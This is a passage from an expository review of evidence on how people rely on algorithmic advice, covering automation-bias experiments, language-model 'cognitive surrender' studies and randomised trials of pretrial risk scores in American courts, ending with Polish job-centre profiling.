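Rare errors also make B harder to audit. If an auditor checks 1,000 claims from the old model and finds that B caught 70 of 100 errors, she can estimate B's catch rate as 70%, give or take about 9 percentage points. If B caught 7 of the new model's 10 errors, the margin is about 28 points, and she cannot rule out that B misses more than half. For the earlier precision, she would need about 10,000 claims and would have to independently determine the correct decision in enough of them to find 100 errors. She can avoid much of this work by planting known errors among the files.

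### Missing outcomes and other aims

The examples so far assume that somebody knows which decisions were right. Field records often cannot show this, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A court learns whether a released defendant commits a new offence, but not whether a detained one would have. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the problem in child welfare, hiring, credit and financial auditing.

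Suppose that 100 defendants have the same risk score. A judge releases 60, of whom 12 (20%) are arrested again, and detains 40. An analyst who assumes the same 20% rate for the detained group concludes that 32 of the 40 were detained needlessly. But the judge may have detained them because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If half of them would have been arrested again, only 20 were detained needlessly. The analyst's method therefore makes the judge's overrides of the score look worse than they were when she had good reasons that the score leaves out. Models trained on such records have the same problem. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), they learn how likely an outcome is among people an expert has already selected, which may not hold for everyone else.

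Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly filled this gap in a study of bail. The court assigned cases to judges at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Outcomes for the additional people lenient judges released showed what might have happened if strict judges had released some of the people they detained. The researchers still had to make assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained.

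Another difficulty is that an official may have aims beyond the outcome the model predicts. This problem is called *omitted payoffs*, and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes it as a mismatch between what matters to the people deciding and what the available labels record. If the rules let an official consider hardship, she might pay an advance to a parent with no other income despite a fraud score of 87. If the claim proved fraudulent, her decision would look like a failed prediction in the records, although she may have predicted the fraud risk accurately and judged that feeding the child mattered more. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by studying judges whom the law allowed to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

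Randomly assigning which cases are decided with the model's output overcomes part of the difficulty. Comparing decisions made with and without the output is enough to tell whether it influences them, even when outcomes are missing. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment also reveals whether the output changes the number of errors, even though nobody can count all the errors in either group.

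Imagine two groups of 1,000 defendants, formed by chance. Judges who do not see the score release 650 people, of whom 80 reoffend and 570 do not. Judges who see it release 700, of whom 100 reoffend and 600 do not. Let N be the unknown number in each group who would stay out of trouble if released. Because chance formed the groups, N is about the same in both. The needless detentions then number N − 570 without the score and N − 600 with it. Adding the released people who reoffend gives

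without the score: (N − 570) + 80 = N − 490

with the score: (N − 600) + 100 = N − 500

The score prevents a net 10 errors, whatever N is. The calculation is valid only if defendants do not know whether the judge saw the score, because knowing might change how they behave after release.

Omitted payoffs are still a problem. In this example, the score leads to 30 fewer needless detentions but 20 more releases that end in a new offence. A court that considers such a release twice as bad as a needless detention would find that the score made its decisions worse. The trial does not determine these weights, and it leaves out any aim that the recorded outcome does not cover, such as protecting a particular witness.

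### Habits that change over time

Randomising case by case also assumes that seeing a score today does not affect how the official decides tomorrow's case without one. She may learn to imitate the score, stop looking for evidence, or lose confidence in the score after it is badly wrong. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with such changes.

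Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of an output on first-time users from the habituation effect, which is how much that effect changes after regular use. If a fraud score raises accuracy by 4 percentage points at first but by only 1 point after a year, the habituation effect is −3 points. An average over the whole year would hide this decline. They also define a skilling effect, found by taking the output away from regular users and comparing them with people who never had it. If the regular users decide worse, they have lost some of the competence they would need to overrule the model.

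Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring these effects by randomising officials instead of cases. Some officials would always see the output, some never would, and the rest would start or stop seeing it at different times. This design needs more officials than a single courtroom has. An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial found no carry-over from one case to the next, but the researchers acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

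## What do experiments show about over-reliance on machine advice?

Experimenters can deliberately give people false risk scores in invented or closed cases, which no court would do to a judge deciding a live case. Because the experimenters know which advice is wrong, they can count how often people follow it.

### Missing what the machine misses

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit and respond to events. Half of them also had a computer that announced events and recommended actions. The students knew the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those with only the gauges. When the computer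 recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

An error of omission is missing an event because the computer did not flag it, and an error of commission is following a wrong recommendation. A benefits official makes an error of omission if she pays a fraudulent claim unread because it wasn't flagged, and an error of commission if she refuses the honest hostel resident because of the score of 87. Requiring officials to review every flagged claim addresses only errors of commission.

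Skitka and colleagues thought that automated cues made people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information" (quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine). Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey developed this explanation in a 2010 review, arguing that people have limited attention and must divide it between an automated aid and their other tasks.

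Suppose a fraud score has been right every time an official has checked it. Checking the next one would take ten minutes and probably change nothing, so she works on another file instead. If that score is wrong, she may never find out, because an honest applicant who gives up does not come back to correct her. Because she hears of no errors, checking seems even less worthwhile. Even if she opens the file, she may miss the error, since people sometimes look directly at contradictory information and fail to take it in.

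Relying on machine advice is sometimes sensible, because nobody has time to check everything. But Parasuraman and Manzey found over-reliance in experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented it. People became complacent mainly when they had several tasks at once. Experiments on legal decisions may therefore understate the problem, since participants usually have one short case to read and no other work.

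### Crime predictions by people who are not judges

In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen showed online workers short profiles of real American defendants and asked them to predict the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. Participants who also saw a risk tool's estimate predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the tool alone. They could not reliably tell how accurate they or the tool had been. They also responded to the tool differently depending on the defendant's race, raising their predictions for Black defendants and lowering them for white ones.

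Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi ran a similar experiment in the same year, using cases from COMPAS records. Their lay participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the machine's advice. This figure understates the advice's influence, since some first predictions already matched the advice. If participants initially disagreed with the machine in 35% of cases, for example, they would have changed their predictions in a fifth of those. Even so, neither experiment suggests that people simply copy a risk score. If accuracy was the aim, participants in both followed the tool too little.

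Neither result shows that a judge should defer more. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, experiments make the comparison between people and tools fair by simplifying the information that real judges have. Someone who sees only a written profile has almost no information that the tool does not also use, and so has little to gain from overriding it. A judge who has just heard a defendant threaten a witness does have such information, and so has more to gain.

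### Advice that fits a stereotype

Three experiments in the Netherlands studied a decision closer to public administration. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and the researchers concluded that there was no evidence of automation bias.

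That conclusion depends on a narrow definition of automation bias, because the experiment tested whether people defer to machines more than to other people. An official who gave too much weight to any prediction, whether from a person or a machine, would show no bias on this test. She would still have automation bias in the usual sense, which does not require trusting machines more than people. The finding does suggest that the problem may have less to do with computers than with official-looking advice in general.

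The second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, occurred with both algorithmic and human advice. An auditor who looked only at average influence could miss it and conclude that officials were deciding independently. For example, if an output has no influence on decisions about four-fifths of applicants and an influence of 0.5 on decisions about the rest, its average influence is only 0.1.

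The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Participants may also have been more careful in a survey that mentioned ethnicity than they would be at work. The evidence for selective adherence in these experiments comes from ordinary citizens, so it does not show that officials behave the same way.

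### Forty clinicians and 200 knees

Medicine offers better evidence on trained professionals, because later surgery or a panel of specialists can often establish the right answer. In one crossover trial, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each checked 200 knee MRI scans for a ruptured ligament twice, once with an AI diagnosis and once without. The order of the rounds was random, and they were 14 days apart. The clinicians had seen examples of the system's mistakes, and the researchers had warned them not to rely on it completely.

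Average accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. The 8,000 pairs of readings also show what happened when the AI was wrong. The last column below is calculated from the trial's published proportions.

| AI diagnosis | Clinician's reading without AI | Share of all readings | How often the clinician was right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80.2% | over 99% |
| Right | Wrong | 10.7% | 97% |
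| Wrong | Right | 7.0% | 76% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.1% | 38% |

Clinicians who had been wrong on their own almost always reached the right answer when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, clinicians who had been right on their own got it wrong about a quarter of the time. These changes from right to wrong made up 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians made when using the AI.

The researchers counted all of these mistakes as automation bias, which probably overstates it. In the last row, where both the AI and the clinician's unaided reading were wrong, the clinician still gave the right answer in the assisted round 38% of the time, against the AI's advice. Clinicians evidently read difficult scans differently from one fortnight to the next, so some who seemed to be misled by the AI might have changed their answers anyway.

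Reading times suggest that the AI replaced some of the clinicians' own searching. Clinicians who were not sports medicine specialists took 16.1 seconds per scan on their own and 8.9 seconds with the AI, while specialists took 8.8 and 8.4 seconds. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, and one called its mistakes "obvious". An agency is therefore unlikely to learn much by asking its staff whether they defer to a score.

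### When two are better than one

The AI in the knee trial was right about 91% of the time, so clinicians and AI together did better than either did alone, which is unusual. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

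Combinations of people and AI tended to lose accuracy in tasks where people chose between options and to do better in tasks where they created something, such as text. Adding the AI tended to improve people's performance when they were better than the AI on their own, but adding people tended to make the AI's results worse when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

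The knee trial suggests another condition, which is that the person and the AI mostly make different mistakes. Clinicians and AI were both wrong on only 2.1% of readings, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 97.9% of the time. The clinicians came close to this partly because they could often tell which diagnosis was right. An online worker who sees only the few facts that a risk tool uses is likely to find the same defendants hard to predict, which leaves the worker less room to improve on the tool. Officials can add more if they have evidence that the model lacks, such as the hostel resident's tenancy agreement.

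Whether people follow AI too much or too little also varies. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) conclude, as their title states, that *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. In the knee trial, overreliance was the bigger problem. Clinicians gave a wrong answer despite a correct AI diagnosis in about 0.6% of readings, while both the clinician and the AI were wrong in about 3%. A general warning to trust the AI less would have worsened underreliance in the first study and might have reduced the clinicians' gains in the knee trial.

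### Language models and cognitive surrender

An official given a score of 87 has to work out what it means, while a language model can supply a conclusion and an argument for it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that a language model's fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

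In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how readily people accept a language model's answers. They used seven puzzles of a kind that tempts people into a quick mistake. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

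The first experiment had 359 participants. The 121 without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The chatbot also made people more confident, with an average self-rating of 77.0% compared with 65.3% for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

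Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgement. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person hands over one step, such as a sum to a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning. An official who asks a model to list the dates in an interview and then checks for contradictions herself is offloading, while one who asks whether the applicant is credible and copies the answer is surrendering.

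The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give by themselves, so many participants would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% gives a better estimate, once adjusted for the fact that participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect on puzzles where they left it closed, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points where they opened it. That is still a large effect for advice that anyone could check with simple arithmetic.

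It is also unclear whether these people stopped thinking, because follow rates include both people who found the chatbot's explanation convincing and people who copied the answer without reading it. The difference matters to an applicant because an official who was persuaded can at least explain what persuaded her.

A second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave expected this to increase reliance on the chatbot, but it did not. Participants under time pressure solved fewer puzzles, but they opened the chat slightly less often and followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% versus 74.6%). Parasuraman and Manzey's account concerns people who must divide their attention among several tasks, so this result does not refute it. A 30-second limit also leaves less time to consult a chatbot, whereas an official with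 thirty files can save time by accepting an answer already on her screen.

In both experiments, trust in AI predicted who followed the chatbot's advice. Scores on a short intelligence test predicted resistance to its wrong answers in the first experiment, but did not predict whether people followed its advice in the second. An agency therefore could not count on preventing over-reliance by choosing reviewers who score well on such tests.

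Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, reports their view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The seven puzzles in their experiments cannot support such a broad claim. Shaw more cautiously calls the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a system with a better record can be sensible.

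*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies the idea of surrender to students. Generative AI reduced the time they spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had saved time without a comparable loss of knowledge. The paper attributes the difference to surrender, because the older tools left the reasoning to the student. If something similar happens to trainee officials, they may never learn enough to notice a bad draft. Learning mathematics differs from deciding cases, though, and experienced officials already have knowledge that students lack.

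The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), treats risks to human autonomy as one of two systemic risks from general-purpose AI, alongside effects on the labour market. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so governments may act too late if they wait or adopt ineffective measures if they hurry. Shaw and Nave's experiments have this problem. They used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and hidden instructions made it wrong far more often than a current model would be on such puzzles. The results show how people respond to wrong answers, but not how often officials will encounter them.

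### Why the results differ

Online workers changed few of their crime predictions after seeing advice, but people solving puzzles followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers. The studies differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the different results, though some of the differences are still informative.

Over-reliance may depend partly on whether people can check the advice. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants without payment or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become more discerning and not just more suspicious. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi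 tested feedback and payment for accuracy in separate experiments on crime prediction. Neither made people more responsive to the machine's advice, and only paying them to follow it did.

Effort helps people solve puzzles because they can work out the answer. Nobody can work out whether a particular defendant will be arrested again, and a single outcome shows little about whether a 30% estimate was sound. Many official decisions involve both kinds of question. Incentives might help an official check whether an address is a hostel, because she can verify it, but they are less likely to help her judge whether an applicant will commit fraud next year.

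Even for the puzzles, the improvement was smaller than the rejection rates suggest. When the chatbot was wrong, participants given payment and feedback solved 45.5% of puzzles, compared with 30.7% for the others. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the rates were 64.2% and 42.4%. Wrong advice therefore left the first group about 19 percentage points below their unaided performance, and the others about 12 points below theirs. Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general but did not reduce the harm from wrong advice.

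The size of the effect also depends on what people have learned to expect from the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

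The knee clinicians resisted wrong advice much better than the radiologists reading mammograms. They had seen examples of the AI's errors instead of ten correct answers in a row, and they could see how confident it was in each diagnosis. The tasks also differed, and it may be easier to recognise a torn ligament than to choose between neighbouring grades of suspicion on a mammogram. Both studies suggest that expertise helps but doesn't fully protect against wrong advice. Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong.

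Errors were also more common in several of these experiments than they would be in a well-tested system. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the last 40 mammograms, and about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People may be less likely to question a system that is rarely wrong when it does fail, but such a system would also cause fewer mistakes overall, so the percentages from these experiments do not apply directly to an agency's caseload.

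Finally, the order of events matters. The participants who changed only 7% of their crime predictions had committed to an answer before they considered the machine's. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat before thinking about the puzzle at all. An official whose screen shows the fraud score as soon as she opens a claim is closer to the second situation, so the low rate of change in the crime experiment gives little reason to think she won't over-rely on the score.

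## What happens when judges receive risk scores?

People in the crime-prediction experiments read short profiles and had at most a payment at stake. A judge, by contrast, may hear from the defendant's lawyer, use the same tool for years and face public anger if someone she releases commits a serious crime. Several research teams have therefore studied what judges do with risk scores in real cases, mostly in American courts.

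### How well the scores predict

Pretrial scores such as the PSA estimate the risk that someone misses court or is arrested again before trial. Sentencing scores estimate the risk that a convicted person reoffends. Both rely heavily on age and criminal record. Pretrial tools have AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 for nine sentencing tools, in studies of more than 500 people. Very few studies report calibration, so a court often cannot tell whether people with a "20% risk" reoffend 20% of the time.

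A tool's accuracy can also vary by place. Policy Research Associates, a research firm, found that a commonly used tool did not accurately predict missed court dates among Native American defendants in rural South Dakota, a group that earlier validation studies had not covered.

Even a modestly accurate risk score could help if judges predict risk less accurately. In Kleinberg and colleagues' study of New York City bail cases, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. In simulations, an algorithm cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. But the simulations assumed that the algorithm made the decisions, and no court allows that.

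### The Dane County trial

The Dane County trial tested how a risk score affects decisions that a person still makes. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the commissioners, the judicial officers who run first hearings, only if the case number ended in an even digit (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). In both groups, the commissioners had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record. The trial covered cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the main published analyses use 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the total.

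Commissioners granted a signature bond, which requires no deposit, in 705 hearings in each group. The PSA changed who had to pay for their release, but not how many people had to. The table below, calculated from the published figures, compares Dane County with a newer trial in Utah.

| | Dane County, without PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
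| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended release without payment | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Cash bail when it did not | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that giving commissioners the PSA did not significantly change how often they made mistakes. A mistake meant either requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble or waiving it for someone who would not have.

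*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which show larger effects for some defendants. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. But across all defendants, 28% of the PSA group and 27% of the other group were arrested again, and the PSA had no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

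Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. Second, bail may rarely change defendants' behavior. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if they had to post a small cash bail. If so, judges could have prevented little misconduct even with perfect forecasts. People with a score of 5 had to post cash bail more often, with no measurable benefit to the public.

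### The same tool in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of the PSA with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges decided online, without a hearing, from the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer and any criminal records they looked up. They therefore had little information about the defendant's circumstances that might justify overriding the PSA.

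The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA and agreed with it less than half the time. But seeing the PSA raised agreement by about 6 percentage points, nearly the same increase as in Dane County. The difference between the two places' agreement rates, 76% in Dane County and 48% in Utah, was already there without the tool. An auditor who had only those rates might wrongly conclude that commissioners in Dane County deferred to the PSA and judges in Utah ignored it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites the finding that English magistrates relied on a few cues, which helps explain how a judge and a points table can agree without either influencing the other.

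Imai, Shin and colleagues also criticise what risk scores predict. A high score means that a defendant is likely to be arrested again if released without bail, but it does not show whether bail would prevent the arrest. Some defendants would avoid arrest with or without bail, and others would be arrested either way. Bail may even cause some arrests that would not otherwise happen. A judge who treats "high risk" as a reason for bail is assuming, without evidence from the score, that bail would help.

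Less rigorous studies report larger effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias. It found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%, which would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%.

### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk score when setting bail and made release without a cash payment the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for these defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. In a separate 2018 article, Stevenson found that the changes in bail decisions faded as judges returned to their old habits.

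The recommendations had a stronger effect in marginal cases. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares Kentucky cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30–40% more common. For example, if judges would otherwise have set lenient bail in half of those cases, they would have set it in 65% to 70% with the recommendation. This is compatible with the small rise in releases, because most cases are not marginal and lenient bail does not always lead to release.

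As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, judges changed their decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, so they were not simply responding to new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that judges face less blame for mistakes when they have a recommendation to follow. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say she followed the official advice. This differs from automation bias, because a judge could read the whole file, form her own view and still follow the recommendation to protect herself. Requiring her to spend longer on each file would do little to prevent this.

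Elections produced a similar pattern elsewhere. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants changed little, so the extra deference does not seem to have made decisions more accurate.

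### Sentencing in Virginia

When sentencing, judges can consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in *State v. Loomis* that they may consider a risk score if it does not determine the sentence. Virginia introduced a score for felony sentencing in the early 2000s to keep low-risk people out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges gave longer sentences in response to higher scores and shorter ones in response to lower scores, but found no detectable reduction in incarceration or improvement in public safety. As in Dane County, the tool changed individual outcomes even though it seemed to have no overall effect.

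Judges often departed from the score when the defendant was young. Young people tend to get high scores because age is a good predictor of reoffending, but a judge may see youth as a reason for mercy. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites this leniency as an example of how experts can reshape an algorithm's effect. Many of these overrides would look like mistakes if they were measured only by reoffending, because that measure leaves out the judge's other goals. This is known as the problem of omitted payoffs.

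Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young defendants would have received longer sentences relative to others. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses the study as evidence that relying on a single proxy, such as reoffending, makes it harder to pursue several aims at once. The simulation assumes that the people judges jailed would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, so it may understate the extra crime because of the selective labels problem.

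In an earlier version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. If regular use made people complacent, one would expect judges to use them more.

### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined whether overrides make decisions more accurate, using 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The algorithm still influenced their decisions, as the release rate dropped by about 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

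A judge may override an algorithm because she wants a different cut-off or because she thinks the score is wrong for a particular defendant. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, they compare those 80 with the 80 who have the lowest scores. If 16 of the judge's 80 miss court or are arrested again, and 14 of the algorithm's 80 would have, the judge has chosen worse than the algorithm, whether or not 80 is the right number to release.

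The algorithm's 80 would include some people the judge had detained. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers used the roughly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how those people would have behaved if released.

On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. These comparisons assume that judges cared only about preventing misconduct, which was the only aim the law in this city allowed. The results were similar for different kinds of misconduct.

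Overrides look better in Dane County. Commissioners there required cash bail in 25% of hearings when they did not have the PSA. Following every PSA recommendation would have raised that to about 36%. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA alone would have imposed bail on more people who did not need it. When they gave the PSA's inputs to a language model, Llama 3, its decisions were also too harsh. But the researchers did not compare decisions at the same bail rate, so the commissioners may have done better by setting a more lenient cut-off rather than by judging individuals more accurately.

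### Does the evidence rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance", and that the fading effect in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias. The randomised trials give these conclusions considerable support. If Dane County's commissioners had simply copied the PSA, they would have required cash bail in every case where it recommended cash bail and in no others, a gap of 100 percentage points. The actual gap was 40 points, compared with 28 when commissioners decided without the PSA.

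Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also rely on how often judges override recommendations, which is weaker evidence. They report that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time. But in Ben-Michael and colleagues' data, 70% is how often judges who did not receive the PSA agreed with it. Judges who received it agreed about 76% of the time. As explained earlier, neither rate shows who decided.

Some over-reliance probably occurred in Dane County, along with a similar amount of useful reliance, even though the error rate did not change. Commissioners had only two possible decisions, so every decision that the PSA changed went either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If the total number of errors stayed the same, these two kinds of change must have been equally common. Agreement with the PSA's recommendations rose by 5.6 percentage points. If all the changes were towards the recommendation,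 the PSA caused a mistake in roughly 3% of hearings and prevented one in another 3%, though the trial cannot measure these shares precisely.

Risk scores can also have stronger effects in particular cases than they do on average. Kentucky judges responded much more in marginal cases, and elected judges responded much more before a vote. A tool's influence doesn't always fade with time. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city still responded to the recommendations more than a decade after the city began using risk scores in the mid-2000s.

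The tools may explain much of the judges' independence. The PSA has nine familiar inputs, all on the printout, so a commissioner can see why someone has a score of 5. It also predicts only moderately well, so a sensible person would give it limited weight. Judges might defer more to a much more accurate system, or to a language model that wrote persuasive reasons, but trials of points-based tools like the PSA cannot show whether they would.

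Nearly all of this research is American, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge. Many American judges face elections, and cash bail is a common outcome. Albright's explanation implies that deference depends partly on who gets blamed for a mistake, so a career judge in another country might respond quite differently to the same score.

### When overrides help

The better and worse judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar observable characteristics. The judges also had similar demographics and experience, although the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference in their performance seems to have come from how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

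The report given to judges in that city included details that did not affect the score, such as homelessness or a threat to a witness. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with such aggravating factors. The worse judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

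Overrides can also add bias among defendants with the same score. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to reject the lenient default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Black defendants in Virginia received longer sentences than the algorithm's advice would predict. These disparities may reflect relevant differences missing from the records, but a court should at least check for such patterns before treating its overrides as a safeguard.

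Racial disparities can grow even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Judges in Kentucky's whiter counties responded more to the new default than judges in counties with more Black defendants, so white defendants benefited more than Black defendants across the state. A review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi covered 21 articles and found little evidence that risk tools worsen racial disparities overall, though few of the studies were high quality.

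Angelova and colleagues estimated what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their figures for individual judges were too imprecise to show which ones did, even with an average of about 600 cases each. That makes it hard to let only the best judges override the algorithm. The researchers suggest training judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, such as whether a defendant can afford bail.

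## What happens when officials receive scores and flags?

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected 54% of the algorithm's recommendations to detain. Counsellors in Polish job centres changed fewer than 1% of the categories their software proposed, and Spanish police leave about 95% of their software's risk ratings unchanged. Differences in psychology can't easily explain so large a gap, since judges and officials presumably think in much the same way. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, argues that research on over-reliance has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

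### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a 24-question questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, such as age and time out of work. A counsellor asked the person the other 16 questions and chose each answer from a fixed list. The software then added up points and proposed a profile. People in profile III, about a third of the total, lost access to most regular employment programmes and could not appeal. The counsellor could change the profile but had to type in a justification, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change.

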